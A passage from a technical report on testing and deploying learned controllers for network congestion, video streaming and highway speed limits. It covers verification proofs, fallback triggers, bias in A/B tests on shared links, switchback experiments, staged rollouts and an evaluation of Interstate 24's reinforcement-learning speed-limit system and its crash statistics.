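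C3 has no complete guarantee, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that training may never produce one. Each proof covers only changes in delay, with throughput, loss and the other inputs fixed at the values measured at that moment. Still, when C3 was trained for the performance property, its 95th-percentile queueing delay was 7–38% lower than Orca's with a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product and 29–78% lower with a buffer of five, at similar link use.

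Some properties concern a sequence of decisions, such as whether a controller eventually speeds up if the network stays uncongested. Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021), in *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a tool called whiRL 2.0 to check this property on a version of Aurora with 30 inputs and 48 neurons in its hidden layer. The tool searched for two consecutive steps in which conditions are excellent and Aurora doesn't speed up. It found none, in a matter of seconds, so Aurora must speed up at least once in every two such steps.

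The corresponding proof that Aurora eventually slows down in poor conditions required sequences of five steps and took about 4.5 hours. Longer sequences are harder because the tool has to consider a copy of the neural network for each step. Another property, that Aurora never slows down in excellent conditions, was false. Amir and colleagues then calculated a limit on how large that mistake could be.

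Several copies of Aurora trained to a similar average reward mishandled different conditions. Some failed when recent measurements varied by a factor of two or more, and others failed when the measurements passed a fixed level. A proof about one trained policy therefore doesn't apply to a retrained one, even if the two perform equally well on average.

These results need rechecking before anyone relies on them. *Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024), which presents a competing tool, reports that whiRL's developers confirmed a mistake in their papers and attributes it to a wrongly encoded property. Such mistakes are easy to make. For example, one of Aurora's inputs is its packet sending rate divided by the rate at which packets arrive. If an engineer defines poor conditions as a ratio of at least 2, even a correct proof doesn't cover a ratio of 1.5, at which a third of the packets may be getting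 lost.

### When a simpler controller should take over

A fallback controller needs a trigger, because the learned policy keeps producing decisions even in conditions it was never trained for. *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rotman, Schapira and Tamar, 2020) compared three triggers in video streaming. The learned controller, Pensieve, picks the picture quality for each roughly four-second section of video. The fallback is a hand-written rule based on how much video the player has stored.

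- **Unfamiliar inputs.** A separate model learns what normal network speeds look like and flags anything unusual. Three flags in a row trigger the fallback.
- **Disagreement about actions.** Five copies of the policy, trained from different random starting points, each choose a quality. The trigger responds when their choices diverge.
- **Disagreement about prospects.** Five neural networks predict the future reward of a single policy, and the trigger responds when their predictions diverge.

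Rotman and colleagues trained and tested Pensieve on six sets of network speeds, two recorded and four artificial. Pensieve beat the hand-written rule every time when the training and test data came from the same set. In the 30 combinations where they came from different sets, it was usually worse than the rule and sometimes worse than choosing video quality at random.

All three triggers improved the average, typical and worst results in the mismatched combinations. The unfamiliar-input trigger had the best average and worst-case results. The trigger based on disagreement about prospects allowed the highest scores, because Pensieve sometimes handles unfamiliar conditions well and this trigger then leaves it in control.

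The trigger based on disagreement about actions worked badly, doing worse on average than random choice. Rotman and colleagues suggest that the five policies had learned different but equally good strategies, so they disagreed even in familiar conditions. The researchers had set the thresholds so that all three triggers performed equally well on familiar data. This trigger's threshold therefore had to allow a lot of disagreement, which made it miss real problems.

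In familiar conditions, false alarms made Pensieve with any of the triggers perform worse than Pensieve alone, though still better than the hand-written rule. A stricter threshold causes more false alarms, while a looser one leaves a failing policy running for longer. Requiring three flags in a row means at least three sections, or about 12 seconds of video, pass before the fallback takes over.

The unfamiliar-input check took about 0.5 milliseconds, and the other two took 3 to 4 milliseconds. These delays are negligible for video or traffic lights, but in a datacentre network with a 10-microsecond round-trip time, even 0.5 milliseconds is 50 round trips. The check would have to run in the background there or use a much simpler model.

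A trigger also can't detect false data that looks normal. A dead detector that reports an empty lane gives the same reading as a working one at night. If the fallback uses the same detector, it may be no better than the policy. At the simulated Bullhead City junction, MaxPressure did far worse than fixed timing when half the detectors failed. A fallback for sensor faults should therefore work without the sensors, even if a more responsive one would handle unusual traffic better.

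A later design, *SafeSABR* (2026), corrects individual decisions instead of replacing the whole controller. It is designed for streaming video over Starlink's satellite network, where bandwidth can drop suddenly. Before each download, it predicts whether the video quality chosen by the policy would leave too little video in the buffer. If so, it switches to the highest safe quality below that one. Otherwise, it keeps the policy's choice. This protection depends on how accurately it predicts the available bandwidth. SafeSABR also records how often it intervenes. This rate is worth tracking for any guard, because a rise can show that the policy is performing poorly before users notice any effects.

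### Rules nobody wrote and controllers nobody coordinates

The main objection to all of these methods is that they enforce only what someone thought to specify. A conflict monitor doesn't protect a pedestrian who waits through ten legal cycles, and *SafeSABR*'s rule protects the viewer's stored video but not other people on the same satellite link. Adding rules after each incident helps with known problems, but every new rule can conflict with an old one, as the deadline did with the minimum green. The guards are still worth including, but operators also need to keep testing a policy's overall effects.

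Controllers that each stay within a limit can also cause problems together. The 100 Mbps link from earlier holds 330 packets without a queue. If a guard stops every sender from having more than 330 packets in transit, one sender can fill the link but can't cause a lasting queue. Ten senders can obey the same guard and put 3,300 packets in transit, which is 2,970 more than the link holds. A buffer of four times the bandwidth-delay product holds only 1,320 of those excess packets, so the router drops the rest.

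Lowering the cap to 33 packets would prevent this, but if only two of the ten senders were active, together they could use just 20% of the link. A good cap depends on how many others are sending, which no sender can observe directly. Limits on traffic signals have the same problem. If a green light that stays within its limits releases 20 cars into a street with room for 12 while the next light is red, the other eight block the junction behind.

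Kushwaha and colleagues describe safety among several learning agents as a young research area with many open problems, partly because a safety limit can depend on the agents' combined actions. It is often more practical to enforce the limit at the bottleneck. Fair queueing does this at a router, even if one of the flows runs a badly trained policy, and a traffic signal can hold back cars when a detector shows that the next street is full. This requires control of the bottleneck, which a company deploying a new sender on the open internet usually doesn't have, so it has to measure how its flows affect everyone else's.

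## Measuring the effect on everyone during a live rollout

Companies usually evaluate a software change with an A/B test. They give the new version to a random few per cent of users or connections (the treatment group), leave the others on the old version (the control group), and compare the two. This works if treating one group doesn't affect the other, but when the groups share a bottleneck, any bandwidth the treated flows gain may come from the untreated ones.

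### Why an A/B test misleads on a shared link

Ten flows share a 100 Mbps link and get 10 Mbps each. The operator moves five of them to a new controller that takes three times as much bandwidth as the old one when the two compete. Those five then get 15 Mbps each and the other five get 5, so the test shows a threefold gain. But when the operator moves the other five too, every flow gets 10 Mbps again.

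| Treated flows | Each treated flow (Mbps) | Each untreated flow (Mbps) | Result of the A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | – |
| 1 | 25 | 8.3 | Threefold gain |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | Threefold gain |
| 9 | 10.7 | 3.6 | Threefold gain |
| 10 | 10 | – | – |

A larger test gives the same wrong answer. The operator needs the total treatment effect, which is the difference between everyone using the new controller and everyone using the old one, and here it is zero. The harm is in the spillover, which is the change for untreated flows compared with a link that has no treated flows. With five treated flows, each untreated flow loses 5 Mbps. A policy trained on a reward like Aurora's, which counts bandwidth taken from others as a gain, could do very well in an A/B test.

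In *Unbiased Experiments in Congested Networks*, Spang, Hannan and colleagues (2021) reproduced the problem in a laboratory with ten applications sharing a 10 Gbps link. Applications that opened two connections got twice the throughput of those that opened one, regardless of how many opened two. When all ten opened two, throughput was the same as when all ten opened one, but the share of data they had to retransmit tripled.

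The bias can also hide an improvement. In every A/B test of pacing, which spaces packets out evenly instead of sending them in bursts, paced connections got half the throughput of unpaced ones and had about as many retransmissions. When all ten connections used pacing, throughput didn't suffer and retransmissions fell sharply. In a comparison of BBR and Cubic, whichever algorithm ran on only one of the ten connections looked much better, but throughput was the same whether all ten ran BBR or all ten ran Cubic.

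### Netflix's paired links

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Netflix capped the data rate of its videos to reduce the load on the internet. Its traffic fell by 25% in many countries and some networks became less congested. However, a later A/B test suggested that capping made congestion slightly worse.

To find out why, Spang and colleagues, some of whom worked at Netflix, used a site where two 100 Gbps links carry similar traffic to the same internet provider. Both links fill up at peak hours. For five days, the researchers capped 95% of sessions on one link and 5% on the other, about 14 million sessions in all. The table shows approximate average throughput, with uncapped sessions on the mostly uncapped link set to 100:

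| | Mostly uncapped link | Mostly capped link |
|---|---|---|
| Uncapped sessions | 100 | 116 |
| Capped sessions | 95 | 112 |

Each column is an ordinary A/B test, and in both, capping appears to reduce throughput slightly. The total effect is the 12% gain from 100 to 112. The mostly capped link carried less traffic, so it filled up later in the day and cleared sooner. This helped every session on it, capped or not, so a comparison within the link missed the benefit.

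The A/B tests were also wrong about delay, showing minimum round-trip time 5% and 12% worse when the total effect was a 24% improvement. Neither test detected that videos started 10% sooner. Both estimated the 33% fall in video data rate fairly well, because the cap acts directly on each session and not through the shared queue. A/B tests can still be useful for outcomes that are affected directly in this way.

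Before the experiment, the link that was later mostly capped had 20% more sessions than the other link in which playback stopped to wait for data. Spang and colleagues think this difference made them underestimate the benefit of capping. Most other measures were close. The experiment would be hard to repeat, since only these two of Netflix's thousands of links were suitable.

Netflix has since tried other ways to reduce its effect on networks. Huang (2025), speaking for the company, reported that combining the choice of video quality with congestion control made traffic less bursty and improved quality for viewers. A thesis, *Making video traffic a friendlier internet neighbor*, describes Sammy, which keeps a video's throughput close to the minimum the video needs. An A/B test does not measure how much a design like this helps other traffic.

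### Switchback designs

A switchback experiment puts nearly everyone on the new controller in some periods and on the old one in others, in random order, so flows using different controllers rarely compete. Ride-hailing and delivery companies use this design for the same reason, according to *Experimenting under Stochastic Congestion* (2023).

A switchback assumes that nothing else important changes in step with the switches, which is why their order should be random. A before-and-after comparison makes the stronger assumption that nothing else important changes at all. Spang and colleagues tested both designs on Netflix data from a week with no capping. The before-and-after comparison wrongly found an effect on most measures, mainly because weekends differ from weekdays, while the switchback found none. When they applied a switchback to the data from the capping experiment, its estimates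 agreed with those from the paired links but had wider margins of error.

A switchback also assumes that one period doesn't affect the next. This fails if flows that started under the new controller are still running when the old one returns, or if a traffic jam outlasts the signal policy that caused it. In *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing*, Hu and Wager (2022) analyze systems where the effects of past conditions gradually fade. They find that halving the error of a standard switchback takes about eight times as much data, compared with four times if nothing carried over. Discarding the data from just after each switch brings this back close to four times.

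Longer periods reduce carryover but provide fewer comparisons. Spang and colleagues suggest starting with one-day periods. If average delay varies by about 10% from day to day, an operator needs roughly 63 days on each controller, or about four months in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 5% difference. Crashes are usually too rare for this method, so road agencies often compare crash counts from before and after a change.

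*Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) warns against using switchbacks where carryover is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly. A controller that keeps learning in service is hard to test this way because it carries what it learned one day into the next. Drivers also adapt, and if they take weeks to find a faster route, a test that changes the signals every day will miss the traffic they add.

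### Cluster designs

A cluster design assigns whole groups, such as all the users behind one link or all the signals in one town, to either the new or the old controller. It assumes that the groups don't affect each other. If an operator assigned 12 neighbouring junctions individually, junctions with the new controller would change the traffic reaching those with the old one. Assigning them as three separate corridors of four would reduce this problem but leave only three groups to compare, and roadworks on one corridor could decide the result.

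The boundaries between groups matter as much as the number of groups. Spang and colleagues think traffic from the two Netflix links probably shared some bottlenecks inside the provider's network at off-peak hours. An operator can reduce this interference between groups by leaving a buffer of junctions or links out of the comparison. It can also combine the designs by switching each cluster on and off at different times.

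### Puffer and simulator-trained policies

Even without interference, small differences take a lot of data to detect. In January 2019, researchers at Stanford began a randomised trial on Puffer, a public website that streams live television. Yan, Ayers and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning in situ* that the site streamed 38.6 years of video to 63,508 people in about a year. The main comparison covered 13.1 years of viewing and randomly assigned each visit to one of five methods of choosing picture quality, without telling the viewer which.

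| Method | Type | Time stalled | Picture quality (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugu | Hand-written planner with a learned predictor | 0.13% | 16.64 |
| MPC-HM | Hand-written planner | 0.22% | 16.61 |
| BBA | Simple rule based on stored video | 0.19% | 16.56 |
| Pensieve | Policy trained in simulation | 0.17% | 16.26 |
| RobustMPC-HM | More cautious hand-written planner | 0.12% | 16.01 |

Fugu was the only method that clearly beat the simple rule on both measures. It reduced stalling by about two seconds per hour of viewing. Only 4% of streams stalled, so chance had a large effect on the averages. With a year of viewing per method, the researchers could not have told a 20% difference in stalling from noise. Even with at least 2.5 years per method, the margin of error was 13–21%. Earlier papers had claimed gains of 3% to 25% based on recorded network speeds or live tests lasting hours or days.

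Pensieve, the video policy from the fallback experiments, had beaten the simple rule in its developers' tests. On Puffer it stalled slightly less but delivered worse picture quality. This may be partly because it was designed to maximise the video's data rate, not the quality measure Puffer used. Retraining it on network speeds recorded on Puffer helped, but it still did worse than the simple rule. A version of Fugu trained in an emulator did far worse than every other method. The successful version was trained on Puffer's own traffic. It learned only to predict how long the next few seconds of video would take to send, and each prediction could be checked almost immediately.

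Puffer had only about 60 viewers at a time across the United States, so viewers in different treatment groups probably rarely shared a bottleneck. That makes the comparison between methods more reliable, but the trial did not measure the effect on other traffic sharing a viewer's connection, such as a video call in the same home.

Later work showed that a policy trained in simulation can work well for real users. In *Plume*, Patel, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that earlier policies trained this way did poorly partly because the training data contained too few slow connections. They rebalanced the data and trained a new policy, Gelato, in simulation. In a year-long test on Puffer covering 58.9 years of viewing, Gelato stalled 81% less than the simple rule and 78% less than an older version of Fugu, with better picture quality than both.

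Gelato had 75% fewer stalls than CausalSim, a hand-written method tuned in simulation. Without rebalancing, it still had 45% fewer, so part of the improvement came from other features of Gelato's design.

Retraining Fugu every day helped less than expected. According to *On Sample Selection for Continual Learning* (2024), it improved picture quality by only 0.17% and reduced stalling by 4.17% over almost three years, compared with a version frozen in February 2019. A frozen policy may still do poorly on a new kind of network. *ReForge* (2026) tested Pensieve on recorded network speeds. On conditions like those in training, Pensieve's average score was 1.588, almost equal to the 1.590 of the best method for each condition. On unfamiliar conditions, it scored 1.988 against 2.618.

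### What the internet standards body asks

RFC 9743, the guidance behind the earlier test matrix, was published in March 2025 and replaced a 2007 version. Besides those tests, Duke and Fairhurst ask how a new congestion controller behaves in extreme congestion. It should either stop sending or slow to one packet per round trip, then keep lengthening the gap between packets if congestion persists. On a path with a 100-millisecond round trip, one packet per round trip is about 120 kilobits per second.

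A new controller should also avoid long queues and sustained heavy packet loss. The first version of BBR caused heavy packet loss when several of its flows shared a small buffer, and Google fixed this in later versions. Developers should consider the effect on live calls, although many widely used calling apps don't fully publish how they control their sending rates. Some network equipment cuts off flows that cause excessive congestion, and a good controller slows down well before that happens.

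Each specification submitted for publication has to state whether the standards body agrees that the controller is safe for the internet, and where people should not use it. But the guidance applies only to developers who seek publication. It sets no pass marks or method of measurement, so the operator has to decide how much throughput other people's flows may lose, how to detect that loss, and when to switch the controller off.

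### A staged rollout

An operator can combine these methods in stages. Early stages expose few people to the untested controller, and a later stage measures its effect at full scale. The percentages below are starting points for a congestion controller.

| Stage | Share of flows on the new controller | What to measure | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run of the measurements | None | Normal variation, and false alarms when nothing has changed | The measurements find no effect |
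| Small test | 1% | Crashes, starved flows, extreme packet loss | No severe failures |
| Switchback on one separate network | 95% on randomly chosen days, 5% on the others | Total effect, and effect on the untreated flows | Both are within limits set in advance |
| Wider release | 10%, 25%, 50%, then 95% | Untreated flows at each step | They do no worse than before, within the limits |
| Regular service | 95% | The same, with occasional days on the old controller | – |

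**Metrics for non-users.** In the ten-flow example, average throughput across all flows is 10 Mbps in every row, so the operator can't detect the harm from the average. It should track untreated flows separately and count how many fall below a usable rate. Because this covers only the operator's own traffic, it can estimate the effect on other companies' users by placing test computers behind the same bottleneck and running Cubic downloads and video calls on them, on days with and without the new controller. For traffic signals, the equivalent metrics are the longest waits for pedestrians and side-street drivers, and queues at junctions just outside the trial.

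The operator should set stopping rules before the rollout starts. Suppose it accepts a throughput loss of up to 5% for non-users. If the estimated change is −1%, with a 95% confidence interval from −3% to +1%, the rollout can continue. If the interval runs from −7% to +3%, the operator should hold at the current stage and collect more data. If it runs from −12% to −6%, the operator should roll back.

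*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) tested a similar rule in a simulation of ride-hailing in New York. Paying drivers to serve some areas can draw them away from others where passengers already wait longest. The rule approved a plan only if a cautious estimate of its effect on those areas stayed within the limit. When losses fell only on those areas, 0.06% of the plans it approved broke the limit, compared with 16% when the researchers used the best estimate alone. However, the rule approved no plan in about a quarter of the runs. It can also fail to protect those areas if effects spread in ways that the model leaves out.

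A rule that stops the rollout whenever treated flows do worse than untreated ones would have rejected pacing in the small test. At that stage, the operator should stop only for severe failures and accept that a few users may temporarily get less bandwidth. Frequent checks also cause false alarms. If each day's data has a 5% chance of triggering one, the chance of at least one in 20 independent days is 64%. The operator can check for severe failures continuously, but should judge smaller effects on dates fixed in advance.

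To allow rollback, the old controller has to stay installed and ready to take over. A switchback tests this repeatedly because it keeps returning to the old controller. The operator should know whether a rollback affects existing flows or only new ones. If it affects only new ones, a long download could keep using the faulty controller for hours. If the controller runs in an app on customers' phones, the company needs to be able to switch it off remotely without an app update. After a rollback, the operator should check that non-users' throughput and delay recover. If they don't, either the harm is outlasting the controller or something else caused it.

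## A worked example: speed limits on Interstate 24

Interstate 24 carries more than 160,000 vehicles a day between Nashville and Murfreesboro in Tennessee. On weekday mornings, stop-and-go waves spread back from the city, and a driver at full speed can suddenly meet cars that are barely moving. Since June 2023, electronic signs have lowered the speed limit for drivers approaching slow traffic. The signs hang from 67 overhead frames, called gantries, spaced about half a mile apart along a 17-mile stretch. There are 34 gantries over the westbound lanes into Nashville and 33 over the eastbound lanes.

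On 8 March 2024, a policy trained by reinforcement learning took over setting the speed limits. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the first such system on a real road. A fuller account, *Real-World Deployment and Assessment...* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), covers about 34 million decisions in the first six months, one per gantry every 30 seconds. The system therefore meets the highest grade of evidence for use, which is continuous service.

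### Eight controllers in training, 34 in testing

Each gantry has its own controller, and all of them run copies of one policy. A controller receives five numbers:

- the traffic speed at its own radar sensor, usually just past the gantry;
- the occupancy there, meaning the share of time that a vehicle is in front of the sensor;
- the speed at the next gantry upstream, the one drivers pass before this one;
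- the occupancy at that gantry;
- the limit that the next controller downstream has just chosen.

Each controller then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph. The controllers choose in turn, starting with the one furthest down the road, so a distant queue affects a controller only through the limits set between them.

The reward has three weighted parts, none of which counts crashes. The adaptability part penalises a high limit in congested traffic. The safety part rewards limits that step down smoothly towards the end of a queue. The mobility part rewards a high limit when traffic is flowing, which stops the policy from posting 30 mph everywhere.

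Zhang and colleagues trained eight controllers together on a simulated seven-mile stretch with four lanes and a two-lane ramp. In the first hour, 1,850 vehicles per lane arrived on the main road and about 1,000 per lane on the ramp. Together, that made about 9,400 vehicles for the four main lanes, or 2,350 per lane, enough to cause a jam. In the second hour, traffic on the main road halved, so the jam could clear. Only 5% of the simulated drivers obeyed the signs, but those who did also held back the cars behind them.

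The researchers then ran the same policy, without retraining, on a simulation of the full 17 miles westbound, with 34 controllers, several bottlenecks and different levels of compliance. This was possible because each controller has the same five inputs regardless of how many controllers there are. Traffic flowed better than under the algorithm that Tennessee had first used, and speeds varied less. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2024), an earlier version of the policy reduced the variation in speed by 30.8% in one simulated scenario but increased delay by 6.5%.

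### Four constraints, worked through

The US manual on traffic signs allows a drop of at most 10 mph between neighbouring signs that lead into slow traffic. A mask on the policy's choices enforces this, so if the next sign downstream shows 30, the policy can choose only 30 or 40. A full warning therefore runs 60, 50, 40, 30, and starts a mile and a half before the 30. Limits can rise by any amount.

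The state's traffic management centre wants speed limits to stay close to actual speeds, so a speed-matching guard checks the policy's lowest and highest choices, 30 and 70 mph. The guard rounds the measured speed up to the next multiple of ten. If the policy chose 30, the guard posts the rounded speed or 10 mph more than the next limit downstream, whichever is lower. If the policy chose 70 in dense traffic, the guard posts the rounded speed. Choices of 40, 50 and 60 pass unchanged, so this guard would not correct a limit of 40 where traffic is moving at 65.

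**Maximum limit.** Some stretches have a permanent maximum of 65 or 55 mph, and operators can set other maximums for roadworks. Where the maximum is 55 mph, the guard lowers a 70 mph limit to 55 mph.

Local rules forbid a sign from showing a higher speed limit than both its neighbours. In the **debounce** step, the guard lowers such a sign to the higher of the two neighbouring limits, so 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50. Otherwise, a driver could speed up for half a mile, about 30 seconds at 60 mph, and then have to brake again.

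In the example below, drivers pass gantry 1 first, and the calculation starts at gantry 7. All seven have a maximum of 70.

| Gantry | Traffic speed (mph) | Choices left by the mask | Policy's choice | After speed matching | Posted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 30–70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 61 | 30–60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 3 | 52 | 30–50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 4 | 37 | 30–40 | 30 | 40 | 40 |
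| 5 | 22 | 30–70 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 54 | 30–60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| 7 | 45 | 30–70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The guards change two of the seven choices. At gantry 4, traffic is moving at 37 mph, so speed matching raises the limit from 30 to 40 mph. At gantry 6, debounce lowers the limit from 60 to 50 mph.

The order of these steps matters because the mask acts before the maximum limit. If operators cap one gantry at 50 mph for roadworks while traffic flows freely, the policy still chooses 70 there, and the maximum limit then lowers it to 50. But the next controller upstream has already received the 70, so it can also post 70, leaving drivers with a 20 mph drop between the two signs. This may be allowed, since the 10 mph rule covers only signs that warn of slowing traffic. The centre's own software also checks every limit before posting it. Even so, anyone who combines several guards should test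 their final combined output, because guards that work correctly on their own can break a rule together.

### Running the policy without letting it act

Before the launch, Zhang and colleagues ran an open-loop test, feeding the policy live data without showing its speed limits on the signs. They adjusted the mask and guards and repeated the test until the behaviour was satisfactory. The open-loop record they later analysed begins on 1 January 2024.

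A test like this exposes the controller to missing readings and delays that a simulator may not include. On I-24, for example, the radar data are averages over 90 seconds. The test also shows when the controller would have warned drivers, but, as with routing, it can't show how they would respond.

After the launch, the two systems swapped roles, so the policy controlled the signs and the older rule-based algorithm ran in open loop. This let the researchers compare both on the same traffic, without the seasonal differences of a before-and-after comparison. The comparison may still slightly favour one system, because the older algorithm was reacting to traffic that the learned limits had already influenced, and this effect is hard to measure.

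Each new version of the software goes through the same steps:

1. Developers debug it with live data.
2. It runs for about a month at Vanderbilt University, where most of the researchers work, on live traffic data but without controlling any signs.
3. In an acceptance test, the team connects it to the state's traffic management software and works through a checklist of expected responses.
4. It goes into service, while a copy called the production mirror helps the team to monitor it and deal with disruptions quickly.

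By December 2024, the team had put 16 releases through this process. The releases included new functions and data feeds, and changes to the policy and its guards.

The project had planned to develop the system with data from the road, but supply problems delayed the gantries until June 2023, so the team used simulation instead. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) advises others to wait until sensors are working and someone has checked their data. It also states that the system is now learning from real-world data, whereas Zhang and colleagues describe a policy trained in simulation and then deployed directly. A buyer should ask which account is correct, because a policy that changes in service needs repeated testing.

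### How often the policy's choice stood

Zhang and colleagues report that the policy operated "up to 98% of the time", with guards overriding it for the rest. That figure leaves out the 12 gantries with a maximum below 70 mph. The table gives the percentage of decisions that no guard changed:

| Direction | All gantries, all day | All gantries, peak hours | 70 mph gantries only, all day | 70 mph gantries only, peak hours |
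|---|---|---|---|---|
| Westbound | 81.3 | 78.4 | 98.4 | 93.0 |
| Eastbound | 87.4 | 84.4 | 97.6 | 86.5 |

Leaving out those gantries is defensible. The policy has no information about local maximums, so in light traffic it keeps choosing 70 mph and the guard harmlessly lowers it. But the all-day figures also include long quiet periods when 70 is right and no correction is needed. The signs matter most at peak hours, when guards changed 7% of westbound and 13.5% of eastbound decisions even at the 70 mph gantries, mostly through speed matching. The eastbound rate may be higher partly because the 34-controller simulation had covered only westbound traffic.

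The percentages also count masked decisions as the policy's own, so they don't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule. They measure only whether a limit satisfied the guards. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* lists the 98% as "effectiveness", but a sign that always showed 70 would also satisfy the guards on an empty road.

### Warnings judged by radar and by cameras

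Zhang and colleagues used a second set of sensors to check whether the signs warned drivers correctly. This system, I-24 MOTION, has 276 cameras on tall poles along a 4.2-mile section of the same road that includes seven of the westbound gantries. It has been operating since November 2022, and its software turns the video into the paths of individual vehicles.

The researchers used the measured speeds to calculate the journeys of imaginary cars, one every 15 seconds in each lane. If a car dropped below 30 mph between two gantries, the sign on the first gantry should have shown 30 when the car passed it. The rate of correct warnings is the share of these cases in which the sign did show 30. A warning was false if the sign showed 30 but the car never went below 40 mph before the next gantry.

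The data came from the morning peak on 15 weekdays in June 2024.

| Controller and its input | Sensors used to judge it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned policy, radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Older rule, radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned policy, cameras (average of all lanes) | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned policy, cameras (each lane separately) | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

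The policy missed 2% of the warnings it should have given according to its own radar data, but 11.4% according to the cameras. Averaging the radar data can produce this gap. Suppose traffic passes a sensor at 40 mph for 60 seconds and at 15 mph for 30 seconds, with the same number of cars passing each second. The 90-second average is about 32 mph, so the policy doesn't post a 30 mph limit. An evaluator using the same data wouldn't count this as a missed warning, even though some drivers slowed to 15 mph.

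The radar also made the policy look worse in one respect, with a false-warning rate of 8% instead of 1.6%. It probably missed slow traffic between sensors, so some correct warnings seemed unnecessary. Because the error can go in either direction, an operator can't correct its own figures by subtracting a standard amount.

The best evidence for the learned policy is that missed warnings fell from 25.6% under the older rule to 11.4%, with no increase in false warnings. Giving the same policy better data, from the cameras, raised correct warnings by another 5.4 percentage points, and setting separate limits for each lane would add about two more. Both of these tests used recorded data, since the signs currently have to show the same limit in every lane.

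The evidence still has gaps. The cameras are independent of the radar, but the university that developed the policy also runs the cameras and carried out the evaluation. The test did not cover eastbound traffic, where the guards change more of the peak-hour decisions at 70 mph gantries than westbound. Zhang and colleagues have published the policy's code with data from one morning peak, so outsiders can check how it behaves in at least that case.

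The policy also reacted faster than the older rule to unexpected jams. The researchers identified 546 of these by hand in radar data from January to June 2024. The policy responded in less than a minute on average and the older rule in 2.15 minutes, while the traffic management centre took more than nine minutes to log an incident. Some staff now treat an unexpected drop in the limits as a sign of a crash and check nearby cameras.

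Part of the improvement may come from a changed setting. Operators told the Tennessee Department of Transportation that the new software had allowed them to cut the activation threshold from 3 minutes to 30 seconds. If the older rule in the comparison still had a longer threshold, shortening it might have produced some of the same improvement. The start times also came from radar, so they exclude the time before a queue reached a sensor. With sensors 0.3 miles apart, a queue that grows backwards at 12 mph can take up to 90 seconds to reach one.

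### The 26% crash reduction

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, the signs reduced the crash rate by 26%. In the results section, the researchers compare the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after. They count the signs as active when they show a speed below the maximum limit. For the year before, they ran old radar data through the algorithm to work out when the signs would have been active.

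| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
| Signs inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |

The 26% appears to be the sum of 14% and 12%. The reasoning may be that without the signs, crashes in slow traffic would also have risen by 12%. Even then, the reduction would be about 23%, from 20.6 (18.4 × 1.12) to 15.8. The total number of crashes hardly changed, but traffic grew by 6.6%, so crashes per vehicle fell by about 5%.

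The active row's reduction would disappear if just 2.6 crashes a month in the second year had been wrongly placed in the inactive row. Such errors are possible because the first year's split between active and inactive comes from a reconstruction and the second year's from the signs' actual records. Chance alone could also explain much of the reduction. The active row represents about 221 crashes in the first year and 190 in the second. If crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a 29% fall to a 4% rise.

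The learned policy ran for only 104 days of the second year, and a rule-based system set the limits for most of the rest, so none of these results is a test of the learned policy. Zhang and colleagues pooled data from both systems to get a larger sample, and they describe the crash results as preliminary. Later summaries omit that caution. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) credits the AI system with a 14% reduction in crashes.

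Missing records add uncertainty. The count includes only crashes that the traffic management centre logged and that caused an unexpected jam. According to the Tennessee report, 36% of the crashes that the cameras detected over about five months were in neither official database. The centre also got better at noticing crashes after the signs went live, so the real reduction could be larger than the recorded one.

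### Evaluations by the state and by another university

The Tennessee report separates the learned system from what came before. It compares each phase with the average for the same dates in earlier years:

| Phase | All recorded crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New signs, June–September 2023 | 448 to 369 (−18%) | 198 to 164 (−17%) | 6 to 4 |
| Rule-based software, September 2023–February 2024 | 827 to 822 (−1%) | 359 to 359 (0%) | 14 to 17 |
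| Learned policy, March–December 2024 | 1,528 to 1,283 (−16%) | 662 to 510 (−23%) | 27 to 30 |

The rule-based software did much worse here than the learned policy, but this may be due more to the winter season than to the software. In their first summer, before either system was in use, the signs did just as well as they later did under the learned policy.

The state also reports that the cost of crashes rose by 14%, or about $32 million, in the learned phase, and attributes the increase mainly to serious injuries. Its own figures don't support that explanation. There were three more serious-injury crashes, which add less than $4 million at $1.25 million each, and one fewer fatal crash, which the state values at $13.2 million.

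Comparing I-24 with nearby roads gives stronger evidence that the signs helped. In the year from July 2023, crashes on I-24 were 2% below their earlier annual average, while crashes on parts of I-65 and I-40 were 13% above theirs. *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies* (Gu and Han, 2025), a University of Tennessee study, used the same kind of comparison in a statistical model. The model predicted 1,314 rear-end crashes over two years without the signs, and the actual number was 1,130, or 14% fewer. Minor-injury crashes were 10.4% below the prediction. Adding up the study's figures for every level of severity gives a reduction of about 6%.

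Variable speed limits have produced similar reductions without a learned policy. Gu and Han cite earlier studies of variable speed limits that found 9–32% fewer injury crashes. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that variable limits on I-95 in Virginia cut the rate of fatal and injury crashes by 22% and the rate of rear-end crashes by 9%.

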